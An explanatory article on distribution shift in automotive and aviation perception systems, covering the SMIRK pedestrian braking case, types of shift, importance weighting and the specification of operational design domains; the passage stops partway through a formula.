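# Distribution shift in safety-critical perception: why operational data never fully covers the situations a deployed system will meet

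## How a perception system is built, tested and released

A perception system uses signals from cameras, radar and other sensors to work out which objects surround an automated machine, where they are and how they move. Cars, aircraft, trains and working machines carry such systems, and a perception mistake can injure or kill. Engineers train most modern perception systems on recorded data, but the world the machine then works in differs from the recordings, which researchers call distribution shift. This difference matters most before release, because much of the evidence that a system is safe enough comes from the same kind of recordings as the training data.

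### From camera image to brake signal

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a small, fully open example of a pedestrian emergency braking system. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, on an empty country road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian, so its figures can't be assumed to hold on real streets. Its parts, however, are typical of such systems.

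When SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, the software computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their present speed and direction. If that time is under four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a neural network, a standard detector called YOLOv5s. The image is a grid of 752 by 480 pixels, each represented by a few numbers for colour. The network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations on these numbers, and the result depends on about 7.5 million adjustable numbers called parameters. The network outputs rectangles, called bounding boxes, that each mark a possible pedestrian and have a confidence score. The software discards every box that scores below a threshold of 0.448.

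A second network then rejects images that differ too much from the training images, and a few hand-written rules reject physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

In a self-driving car, the output is a longer list that includes vehicles, cyclists and lane edges as well as people. This list goes to a planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the planner does not account for them.

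Borg and colleagues found that SMIRK could cause harm by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something that is not a pedestrian, which engineers call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but also more controllable, since the driver can still brake, whereas the driver can do nothing about sudden full braking. Lowering the confidence threshold reduces the number of missed pedestrians but increases ghost braking.

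### Why the detector learns from examples

Some safety rules are easy to write down. A factory robot with a laser scanner can compare its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle and stop in time. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) explains why this rule does not work for a car. A car that stopped for every object in range would be of little use, so it has to treat a pedestrian differently from a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal does not contain enough information to tell them apart. A camera image does, but nobody knows how to write "pedestrian" as a rule about pixels, because people vary in size, face different directions, carry umbrellas and stand half hidden behind vans.

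*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch, 2024) uses a single road intersection as an example. Engineers can describe its lanes, traffic lights and road users, but a detailed specification is impossible because it would also have to cover illumination, colour and texture, which make the number of combinations practically infinite.

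Developers collect images with the pedestrians marked and use them in place of a written specification, so anything missing from the images is also missing from the specification. During training, a program runs the network on an image, measures how far the network's boxes around pedestrians are from the correct ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times.

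### Training, validation and test data

A network with millions of parameters can fit accidental features of its training images, so its score on those images overstates how well it performs on new ones. Developers therefore divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the parameters and the validation set to make the remaining choices, such as the confidence threshold. They hold back the test set until those choices are final.

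The SMIRK team trained its detector on about four fifths of the development images and used the other 27,843 to choose the threshold. It then tested the detector on 139,526 images, and engineers from a partner company who had taken no part in the development tested it again on a separate set of 208,884. The requirement allowed the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. On its own, the detector missed 0.28% of them in the first test and 0.18% in the second.

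A figure like 0.28% is an estimate, and it takes a few symbols to say of what. Let x be an image, y the correct output for it, and f the detector. Let L(f(x), y) equal 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian and 0 if it does not. The images come from some source, which statisticians describe as a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y). The true miss rate of the detector on that source is the expected value

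R(P) = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) ~ P.

Nobody can compute this directly. The test score is the average over n test examples,

R̂ = (1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

To estimate R(P) from R̂, statisticians assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) comes from the same distribution P and that no pair carries information about another. Under that assumption, R̂ equals R(P) on average, and its typical error is √(R(P)(1 − R(P))/n). With 10,000 independent images and a true miss rate of 0.5%, the typical error is only 0.07 percentage points.

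Independence is already doubtful in most driving data. The pedestrian images in SMIRK's first test set show two human figures in 1,232 scripted scenes, at ten frames per second. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the images contain much less information than the same number of independent images would. This makes the estimate less precise, but it is still an estimate of R(P).

The "identically distributed" half causes the worse trouble. In operation the images come from a distribution Q, and the number that matters for safety is R(Q). Two steps lead there from the test score:

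1. R̂ is close to R(P). Statistics supports this step, and more test data strengthen it.
2. R(P) equals R(Q). This holds if P and Q are the same distribution. If they differ, nothing in the test guarantees it.

The second step fails when the inputs in operation come from a different source than the test data. A larger test set from the old source does not help, because it only makes the estimate of R(P) more precise.

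SMIRK's results show how large the effect can be. In the first test, the detector missed 191 of 135,139 pedestrians, or 0.14%. Of these, 169 were at the edge of the image, partly outside it. Only 778 images showed a pedestrian in that position, so the miss rate for them was 22%. If the car drove where one pedestrian in ten appeared at the edge of the image, instead of one in 174, the same detector would miss about 2.2% of pedestrians overall, some fifteen times the rate in the test. This assumes that the miss rate within each group stayed constant.

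That calculation only changes how often a familiar case occurs. The team also used different human figures in different data sets, so the second test contained three that were absent from the training images: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Switching on the check for unfamiliar images raised the miss rate within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. The check rejected the other two figures far less often, although they were also absent from the training images, and this difference would have been hard to predict from the list of figures alone.

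Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, trained a pedestrian detector on 6,000 images from KITTI, a data set of real recordings from around the German city of Karlsruhe. They measured its mean average precision, a score out of 100% that falls when a detector misses pedestrians or makes false detections. The detector scored 88.0% on KITTI's own test images but 11.1% on BDD100K, a collection of American driving footage that includes night, rain and snow. The same type of detector scored 67.3% on BDD100K after training on 6,000 of its images, so the greater difficulty of the American images explains only part of the drop. The training sets were small and the networks started from random parameters, so a commercial system trained on far more data would probably lose less.

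A drop is the usual result. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, also found sharp drops in performance when they moved detectors from one data set to another, even when they scored only the object classes that both sets shared. Published benchmark scores do not show these drops because, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, the test images are assumed to have the same distribution as the training images.

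Abrecht and colleagues doubt that developers can make P fully match Q by recording in the right places. Development data are only a sample of the world the car will drive in, and the way the team collected them may have skewed them. Road traffic is so varied that even an approximately i.i.d. sample is very hard to obtain. The world also changes after the recording ends.

### Hazards without a broken part

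No component failed in the move from KITTI to BDD100K. The software ran as written, and the network computed what its parameters specified. This is a problem for traditional safety engineering, which was developed to deal with faults. ISO 26262, the main standard for car electronics, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failing chip or a programming error.

A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The causes it lists include a function's inability to perceive the environment correctly, and it specifically mentions machine learning as an area where such causes are relevant. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The standard calls the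 circumstance that leads to this mistake a triggering condition.

In this standard, a hazard is a potential source of harm that the vehicle's behaviour creates, such as sudden braking in front of other traffic. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A miss rate does not measure risk on its own, because it counts a pedestrian missed at 45 metres the same as one missed at 10 and leaves out what the rest of the car does next.

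Errors in the test can also be harmless on the road. Borg and colleagues counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. Some boxes around distant children fitted too badly to pass, so the test counted them as false detections, although braking for those children would have been right.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios, meaning short sequences of events on the road, by two properties. As Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, put it, a scenario is either known or unknown, and either hazardous or not hazardous. Applied to a pedestrian detector, the division might look like this:

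| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses in daylight; tests show reliable detection | A pedestrian steps in from the edge of the image; tests show frequent misses |
| **Unknown** | Someone wears a garment that the developers never considered, and the detector copes | Someone wears a garment that the developers never considered, and the detector fails |

Whether a scene is "hazardous" depends on the system as well as the street, since the same scene can be harmless for one detector and dangerous for another. Developers can't tell which of the two cells in the bottom row a scene belongs in until someone tests the system on it.

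Developers can work on known hazardous scenarios directly, for instance by adding training data, fitting a wider lens or restricting where the system may operate, but they first have to find the unknown ones. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) stresses the standard's point that the size of each group represents the number of scenarios in it, not the amount of risk. Many unknown scenarios may add little risk if all of them are rare and mild, while a single common one can account for most of the total risk.

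Before release, the developers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian recognition alone required 34 separate items, including the data requirements, the data sets, the test results and a log of erroneous behaviour. The team made the stated use about as narrow as it could, with a speed limit of 70 km/h and no other traffic. The team also tested the complete braking system in 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked in every one and avoided a collision in 23; in the other two the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead of the car.

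No safety case reduces risk to zero. ISO 26262 defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures" (quoted in Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). For a perception system at release, this is the total harm still expected from known and unknown situations, and developers must argue that it is low enough. They can use tests to support that argument for known situations. Unknown situations are those nobody has identified, and a test set drawn from the same recordings as the training data will tend to lack the same ones.

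## What distribution shift is and what it is not

Distribution shift is a difference between two joint distributions of inputs and correct outputs: P_dev(x, y), the source of the development data, and P_op(x, y), which the system meets in operation. They are the P and Q of the miss-rate calculation above, under more descriptive names. Shift exists whenever

P_dev(x, y) ≠ P_op(x, y).

Distribution shift is defined without reference to the detector, so a large shift may not reduce a given detector's performance, while a small one can be dangerous, as the few pedestrians at the edge of SMIRK's images showed. Whether engineers can still use their old test results depends on which part of the joint distribution has changed.

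### Which part has changed

The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting a joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

For a pedestrian detector, P(x) is how often each image occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability that each answer is correct for a given image. P(y) is how often each answer occurs, such as how often a pedestrian is present, and P(x | y) describes what images with a pedestrian look like.

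In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs (covariates), P(x), changes while P(y | x) stays the same. If a train's camera recorded its data in summer, snow in January changes the images, but the correct label for a person on the track is still "person". Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list several causes, including heavier rain than the designers expected, an American car imported to Britain, and a software module that assumes Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

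In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a drone that looks for people on the ground before an emergency landing might be trained on flights over a park on weekday mornings, then flown there on Sunday afternoons. The people and the grass look much as before, but there are far more people. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes a correction for this case using Bayes' theorem. If one image patch in 100 showed a person in the development data and one in ten does now, the odds that any given patch shows a person rise by a factor of (0.1/0.9) / (0.01/0.99) = 11. A blurred patch that used to have a 50% chance of showing a person now has about a 92% chance.

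The blurred patch also shows how label shift differs from covariate shift, under which its chance would have stayed at 50%. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. An engineer who has only unlabelled images from operation, and notices more blurred upright shapes than before, could attribute them to either shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) goes further, stating that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two. Telling them apart then requires knowing how the change came about.

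Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), which means that the correct answer for the same input changes. When a train crosses a border, its camera may record a familiar pattern of signal lamps that has a different meaning on the other network. Sometimes only the labelling rule differs. *BMD-45* (2026), which introduces a data set from urban traffic cameras, draws its boxes for two-wheelers around both the vehicle and the rider, while another data set, IDD, usually boxes the vehicle alone. A detector trained under one rule can score badly under the other even if it finds every motorcycle.

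Semantic shift occurs when a deployed system meets kinds of object or situation for which it has no category. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a data set of street scenes. Cityscapes has no class for dogs, so any class the network assigns to the dog's pixels is wrong. Electric scooters are a milder case. Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector developed before scooters appeared to classify a rider as a pedestrian, which is nearly right but gives the planner a poor basis for predicting the rider's speed.

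Authors use the term "semantic shift" in different ways. Ferreira and colleagues call the dog a "novelty" and use "semantic shift" only for known objects that look unusual, while Hodge and colleagues use it for label and concept shift. Below, it always means a missing category.

The sensor can also change as cameras age and vibration loosens their mountings. Slight blur usually causes covariate shift, because the pedestrian is still recognisable. If the blur gets so bad that a pedestrian and a post produce the same image, P(y | x) changes as well, and even a perfect detector would make mistakes.

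### Day and night

Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 6% at night, and one in ten pedestrians in the test data appears at night. The test reports a miss rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%.

The car then goes into service in a city where four in ten of the pedestrians it meets are out after dark. The true miss rate there is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.0%.

The rate has doubled, although the detector is the same and has met both day and night before. Engineers can repair the estimate without collecting any new images, by a method called importance weighting. They multiply each test result by

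w(x) = P_op(x) / P_dev(x),

which says how many times more common that input is in operation than in the test. A daytime pedestrian gets the weight 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 and a night-time pedestrian gets 0.4/0.1 = 4. The weighted average is

0.9 × (2/3) × 1% + 0.1 × 4 × 6% = 3.0%.

This works because P_dev(x) cancels. With L equal to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, as before,

E_dev[w(x) · L] = Σ P_dev(x) · (P_op(x) / P_dev(x)) · L = Σ P_op(x) · L = R(P_op),

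where the sum runs over all inputs and, for each input, L stands for its average over the possible correct answers. That average is the same in both places only if P(y | x) is the same, so the method in this form needs covariate shift.

The weighted estimate is less precise than one from a test of the same size drawn from the city itself. If the test contains 10,000 independent pedestrians, 1,000 of them at night, the weighted estimate has a typical error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with about 0.17 for the city test.

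Weighting by day and night also assumes, less visibly, that night in the test data resembles night in the city. Suppose the 6% night-time miss rate combines 4% on lit streets and 14% on unlit ones, and four fifths of the night-time pedestrians in the test were on lit streets. If only half of the city's night-time pedestrians are on lit streets, the night-time miss rate there is 9% and the overall rate is 4.2%, but weighting by day and night alone still gives 3.0%. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines the general problem that a shift can be a covariate shift when x is the full input but not when engineers reduce x to a few features, such as the time of day.

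### When the data contain no night at all

If the test data contain no night-time pedestrians, P_dev(x) is zero for every night image and the weight 0.4/0 is undefined. The weighted average then covers only the daytime part and comes to 0.6 × 1% = 0.6%, a fifth of the true rate. Without night data, the detector's miss rate at night could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the true overall rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 40.6%. The 40% of pedestrians that the data do not represent at all is called the missing mass.

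The support of a distribution is the set of inputs and outputs with non-zero probability. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proved that the weighted average equals the true risk if the support of the development data covers that of operation, and is too low if it does not. The proof assumes a loss that is never exactly zero. For a miss rate, the estimate could still be right, without anyone knowing, if the detector happened to miss nobody in the part of operation that the development data does not cover.

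Weighting corrects for a change of proportions, but a loss of support requires new data or some reason to believe that the detector works where no one has tested it. Fang and colleagues also warn that the usual statistical tests for shift can't distinguish the two problems, because they detect a difference in either case. Their method uses a small number of labelled examples from operation to estimate separately the part that the training data doesn't cover. In a toy experiment with training data from two squares of a four-square grid, one labelled example in each square was enough for the method to work where ordinary weighting failed completely. Before release, however, developers don't have labelled examples from operation.

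The two problems are not sharply distinct for a finite data set. If the test contained ten night-time pedestrians, the weights would be defined, but the estimate of 3.0% would have a typical error of 3 percentage points. A condition therefore counts as part of a data set's support only if the data contain enough examples of it to be useful.

### Described conditions and pixels

Engineers don't plan data collection pixel by pixel. They work with descriptions such as "night, rain, two lanes, cyclists present", and they list the conditions under which the system should work in its operational design domain (ODD). Abrecht and colleagues separate the distribution of these described conditions from the distribution of what the sensor records under them. With w for the description, the two combine as

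P(x) = Σ P(x | w) · P(w).

A shift in P(w) changes how often conditions occur, for example by bringing more rain or more cyclists. Engineers can count such conditions, compare the counts with what they expect in operation, and weight the test results accordingly. A shift in P(x | w) does not change these counts. It can come from another camera model, different image processing, or simulated images in place of real ones. A data set can therefore match its ODD in every condition engineers count and still differ from operation in the pixels the network receives.

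Sikar and Garcez (2022), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, produced a shift of this kind by changing only the brightness of the image. They trained a network to steer a car in a driving game, then added the same number to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The road and the car's position stayed the same, so a written description of the scene would not have changed. The steering stayed usable up to a limit between +40 and +80, and at +120 the network no longer followed the track.

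Data sets can also lack descriptions of some conditions. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, compared what developers can learn about existing driving data sets after recording. Developers can recover the road layout from online maps and estimate the weather from weather archives, but the data sets rarely label temporary changes such as construction sites, and no comparable database lists them. If construction sites become more common, P(w) shifts in a condition whose frequency nobody has measured.

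### What shift is not

A case being rare is not evidence of distribution shift. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, both in the data and on the road, the two distributions match. The detector may still miss half of all wheelchair users because it was trained on so few examples of them. Those misses would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall miss rate, so they are hard to notice in the average. This is a serious safety problem, but making the test data more like the road would not reveal it.

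"Out of distribution" describes a single input, while shift is a relation between two distributions. The day and night example contains a shift even though no single image is unusual. Whether an input is out of distribution also depends on the reference point, as Hodge and colleagues show with traffic signs. For a car developed for the European market, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD but may be outside what the network has learned, because the training data hardly contain it. The network may also fail on a sign that is in the training data, because the training settings that gave the best overall score did not teach it that sign. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some unusual inputs are harmless and some ordinary ones are dangerous. They would rather judge a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether to trust the network, by the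 wrong predictions it catches.

According to Abrecht and colleagues, a triggering condition in ISO 21448 activates a weakness in a component, which then gives a wrong output that may lead to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. In one of their examples, the condition is an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop. The network had not been trained on such signs, so it misreads this one and the car drives on. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also means stop, the car stops and there is no hazard. A triggering condition can occur without any shift, as when pedestrians at the edge of the image triggered misses in SMIRK's own test data. Shift matters for safety largely because it makes such conditions more frequent or brings new ones.

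Adversarial inputs come from someone who wants the network to fail. Ferreira and colleagues mention black lines that an attacker paints on a road so that a car detects them as lane markings. Such an input can be a triggering condition, and if attacks become common they also shift P(x). But the attacker picks the input because the network fails on it, so P_op depends on the detector. A test score weighted by how often such lines appeared in the past would be little help in predicting how the detector performs under the next attack.

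### Four hard cases

The type of shift depends on what the system is supposed to output. If the network reports only vehicles and people, the correct output for a flooded street is still a list of vehicles and people, so the flood is a covariate shift. For the system as a whole, which has no category for water, it is a semantic shift, and the car may drive into deep water even though the network's output is correct. Suppose the developers then add an output for drivable road and label puddles as drivable. Water that looks the same on camera can be five centimetres deep or fifty. Nearly all of it was shallow in the recordings, but much of it is deep after a storm, so P(y | x) has changed. More images from the same camera won't show how deep the water is, so the system needs to get the depth from another source.

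Whether a traffic light that has lost power is a case of semantic shift or label shift depends on the network's categories. If the only categories are red, amber and green, it is semantic shift. If there is also a category for "off", and the data contain some dark lights, a power cut causes label shift, because dark lights go from very rare to normal across a whole district. Importance weighting then gives the correct average miss rate, but the average understates the problem because every junction on the route is dark at the same time. The planner also needs a rule for what to do once the network has correctly classified a light as "off".

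A child in a dinosaur costume is a pedestrian, a category the network already has, so the costume is a covariate shift. The shift is a loss of support if the data contain no costumes, or a change in proportions if they contain a few and costumes become more common at Halloween. Ferreira and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a pedestrian detector trained in summer is used on people in winter clothes. They suggest that looking for faces might work better there than looking for whole bodies, though this would not help if the child's costume included a mask.

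A new camera mount looks like the simplest of the four, but for the many detectors that output distances, the type of shift depends on whether the network receives the camera's position. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) describes the change as a shift in the distribution of images, from p(I | C_train) to p(I | C_test), where C is the position and type of the cameras. Suppose a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road sees a pedestrian's feet at a point in the image that corresponds to 30 metres. If a mechanic lowers the camera to one metre, feet at the same point in the image belong to a pedestrian 20 metres away. For a network that receives only the image, the same input now has a different correct answer, which is concept shift. If the network also receives the camera's position, the input is new, which is covariate shift, and the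 development data have no support at that position.

### How much accuracy detectors lose

Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, measured the effect of moving the cameras. In a simulator, they placed two sets of six cameras on the same car, one at positions typical of an SUV and the other 50 centimetres lower and closer together, as on a very small car. Both sets recorded the same scenes at the same moments, so only the viewpoint differed. The team trained six detectors on 700 scenes from one set of cameras and tested them on 150 other scenes from both.

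Switching to the other cameras lowered the detectors' mean average precision by 19.6 points on average. The drop was similar in both directions, which suggests that each detector had adapted too closely to its own viewpoint and that neither viewpoint was much harder. The average loss was about 7 points for the two versions of the BEVFormer detector and 37 for the StreamPETR detector. StreamPETR scored 17.3% on the lower cameras after training on the SUV cameras, compared with 52.7% after training on the lower ones. Embacher and colleagues then used software to redraw the SUV training images from the lower cameras' viewpoint. This cut the average loss on the small car from 18.5 points to 7.8, so developers can sometimes restore lost support without collecting new driving data.

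Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, tested the same idea with 14 camera arrangements. Three of their four detectors failed almost completely when the field of view differed from the one in training. The detectors were weak even on the arrangement they had trained on, averaging between 9% and 16%, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a commercial system. Both experiments are also simulations, but they change one thing at a time, which is nearly impossible on real roads.

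Weather experiments with real images are harder to interpret. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, the American driving footage mentioned earlier. They then tested them on clear images from the same collection and on fog, rain, snow and night images from another data set, ACDC. These are the mean average precision scores, in percent, for the detector that did best in clear weather, YOLO11m:

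| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83.1 | 82.6 | 78.4 | 83.5 | 65.2 |
| Person | 63.9 | 57.3 | 48.8 | 57.5 | 41.8 |
| Truck | 63.4 | 65.9 | 49.9 | 39.2 | 5.7 |
| Bus | 62.3 | 69.3 | 29.9 | 26.0 | 13.9 |
| Average | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.7 |

The average fell by 54% at night, and the other four detectors lost between 50% and 63%. But the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, and these two classes make up half of the average. For cars and people alone, the loss at night is about 27%. In fog, the average did not fall, because better scores for trucks and buses offset a drop of a tenth in the score for people.

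Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the environment, which their design doesn't support because the cameras and places changed along with the weather. Testing on clear-weather images from ACDC's own cameras and streets would have separated the two effects. Darkness probably explains much of the night-time loss, which is large for all five detectors and in every class. The smaller differences in rain and snow could partly come from the change of data set.

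These scores also don't translate directly into miss rates like the 1% and 6% above, because average precision combines results over many confidence thresholds. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that it does not directly show how many objects a detector misses at the one threshold a car uses. Mahin and colleagues also report that the detector found 55% of people in clear weather and 36% at night. These figures count every labelled person, however small or far away, so they look much worse than SMIRK's result for pedestrians within 50 metres.

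*BMD-45* examines a change of place by comparing detectors that watch traffic through fixed cameras. One detector scored 83.8% on the new data set when trained on images from it, but 33.6% when trained on an older set, UA-DETRAC, even though the test included only cars, buses and vans, which both sets label. Differences in labelling can exaggerate such gaps. When Chakraborty and colleagues converted each predicted label to the closest label in the target data set, scores improved, but in the hardest cases most of the loss remained. *BMD-45* offers another explanation for the low score after training on UA-DETRAC, which is that the older set's 1.21 million boxes show only about 8,200 different vehicles.

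## How an operational design domain is specified

Detectors lose accuracy when conditions change, so developers use the operational design domain (ODD) to limit where and when a system may work. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE that also defines the levels of driving automation. DGITM (2022), a French government paper on describing ODDs, gives the definition roughly as the conditions for which engineers designed an automated driving system, including limits on environment, place and time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The J3016 definition builds on a 2016 definition from the US Department of Transportation, which also named road types and speed range.

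Both definitions leave the list open with the phrase "including but not limited to". A developer could satisfy them with "motorways in good weather", but a tester could not use that description because it doesn't define how much drizzle still counts as good weather.

### The ISO taxonomy

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), gives developers a common list of conditions and a format for writing them down. It applies mainly to level 3 systems, which hand control back to a human when they reach their limits, and level 4 systems, which can stop safely by themselves. A level 5 system would work everywhere, so its operational design domain would have no limits.

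The standard sorts conditions into three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in place: zones, junctions, special and temporary structures, and the drivable area with its lanes, signs, edges and surface. Traffic lights and movable bridges also count as scenery, although they change. Environmental conditions are temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and the data connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

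Each group divides into finer attributes, and developers decide how much detail to specify. A developer who names only a broad attribute is still responsible for the predefined sub-attributes below it. For each attribute, the developer writes an inclusion, an exclusion or a condition, with a boundary that two people would measure the same way, such as "rain up to 4 mm per hour" rather than "light rain".

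For an imaginary urban shuttle, a short ODD might look like this:

| Group | Attribute | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Route | Included: a 3.2 km loop between the station and the hospital |
| | Road | Included: asphalt, lanes at least 3 m wide, gradient up to 8% |
| | Junctions | Included: crossings with traffic lights. Excluded: roundabouts |
| | Roadworks | Excluded |
| Environment | Rain | Included: up to 4 mm per hour |
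| | Snow | Excluded |
| | Fog | Included: visibility of at least 100 m |
| | Light | Included: daylight, and street lighting of at least 10 lux |
| | Data link | Condition: the control room has a working connection |
| Dynamic | Road users | Included: pedestrians, cyclists, cars, buses. Excluded: trams |
| | Shuttle speed | Included: up to 25 km/h. Condition: up to 15 km/h after dark or in rain |

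One morning, firefighters lay a hose across the loop. The table doesn't mention hoses, so whether the situation is inside the operational design domain depends on a rule for unlisted conditions, which the developer has to set in advance.

A shuttle may meet something that the table in its operational design domain (ODD) omits, such as a hose lying across the road. If the rule forbids everything the table omits, the shuttle has to stop at the hose. The table also omits pigeons, prams and parked bicycles, so a shuttle that followed this rule literally could not operate. If the rule allows everything the table omits, the shuttle may drive over the hose, and the developer has unknowingly claimed that this is safe. A workable ODD probably needs a strict rule for routes and weather and a looser one for small objects. Someone then has to decide which rule applies to hoses, and the shuttle has to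 detect the hose either way.

The developer could also define exclusions by a measurable property instead of by name, for example by excluding any object on the lane more than 3 cm high. This would cover hoses, branches and lost mattresses even if no one had thought of them, but not a film of diesel, which is too thin.

### The vehicle's domain and the place's domain

An ODD describes the conditions a vehicle is designed to operate in. ISO 34503 uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the real conditions where the vehicle will operate. For the shuttle, this domain covers everything that happens on the loop, including hoses and the tram a museum runs every May.

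The standard's two descriptions of how the target domain relates to the ODD are hard to reconcile. It first says that the target domain is "often" a superset of the ODD, meaning that the place contains conditions the vehicle can't handle. A few lines later, it says that the ODD of any system operating there is expected to be the superset. The first statement seems to describe what usually happens, and the second what a city would want when it buys a shuttle service. In most real cases, neither domain contains the other. The shuttle's ODD, for example, includes fog that its town may never have and excludes the trams that run there.

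ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain. Its answer is to define the boundary objectively and give the vehicle a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping at the kerb, for when the vehicle leaves the ODD. The vehicle therefore has to compare its limits with the conditions around it at that moment, which ISO 34503 calls the current operational domain. The standard does not set requirements for monitoring those conditions.

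The fallback protects the shuttle only against conditions outside its ODD. Let O be the conditions in the ODD, T those in the target domain and D those that the development data contain in useful number. Conditions in T but not in O, such as the museum tram, should trigger the fallback. The more awkward conditions are those in

(O ∩ T) \ D,

which the ODD allows and the place contains but the data lack. If the team recorded no cyclists in fog, a foggy morning with cyclists is still inside the ODD. The shuttle has no reason to stop, and nobody knows how well its detector works there.

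### Two levels in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "ODD" more narrowly, to describe the machine-learning component rather than the whole system. Its concept paper on machine learning calls the whole system's conditions the operational domain, which corresponds roughly to a car's ODD. Aircraft engineers already record the conditions for which they design a product, but EASA considers that practice too informal for systems that learn from data. It also considers a description of the whole system too coarse for choosing training images. The paper gives guidance ahead of formal rules and covers only models that do not change after approval.

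The component's ODD is a refinement of the system's domain. An invented example shows what that involves. Suppose a camera system helps pilots find the runway, and its operational domain allows daylight approaches at 120 knots, in crosswinds of up to 20 knots, to runways at least 30 metres wide. The engineers could derive the network's ODD in four steps:

1. They work out how each condition changes the image. A camera can't see wind, but the pilot has to point the nose into a crosswind to stay in line with the runway. The angle is arcsin(20/120), or about 9.6°, so the runway can appear almost 10° to either side of the centre.
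2. They convert the limits into units that apply to the network's input. From 3 km away, a runway 30 metres wide spans 30/3000 = 0.01 radians, or 0.57°. If the camera has 50 pixels per degree, the network must recognise runways only 29 pixels wide.
3. They add conditions that the system's description had no reason to mention, such as exposure time, dirt on the lens and image compression.
4. They record which conditions depend on each other. A low sun straight ahead, for instance, occurs only on certain runway headings at certain hours.

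The engineers then use this ODD to select, collect and prepare the training data, and to monitor the data that the network receives in flight. EASA therefore calls a correct and complete ODD a prerequisite for data of adequate quality. An omission from the ODD can weaken both the training data and the monitoring. For example, if nobody thinks of insects on the lens in the third step, nobody collects images with them or designs the monitor to detect them.

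### Calculating the domain from recordings

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) calculate the operational design domain (ODD) from recorded conditions instead of having experts write it down in advance. They argue that experts can often state the range of a single parameter, such as altitude, but find it almost impossible to specify beforehand how parameters depend on each other when something as complex as weather is involved.

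The method treats each recorded condition as a point in a space with one axis per parameter. Each point xᵢ gets a bell-shaped function, called its affinity, that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ · Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ).

Here k runs over the parameters, and σᵢₖ is the square of the bell's width along parameter k. The program combines the bells into a single score,

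α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x)),

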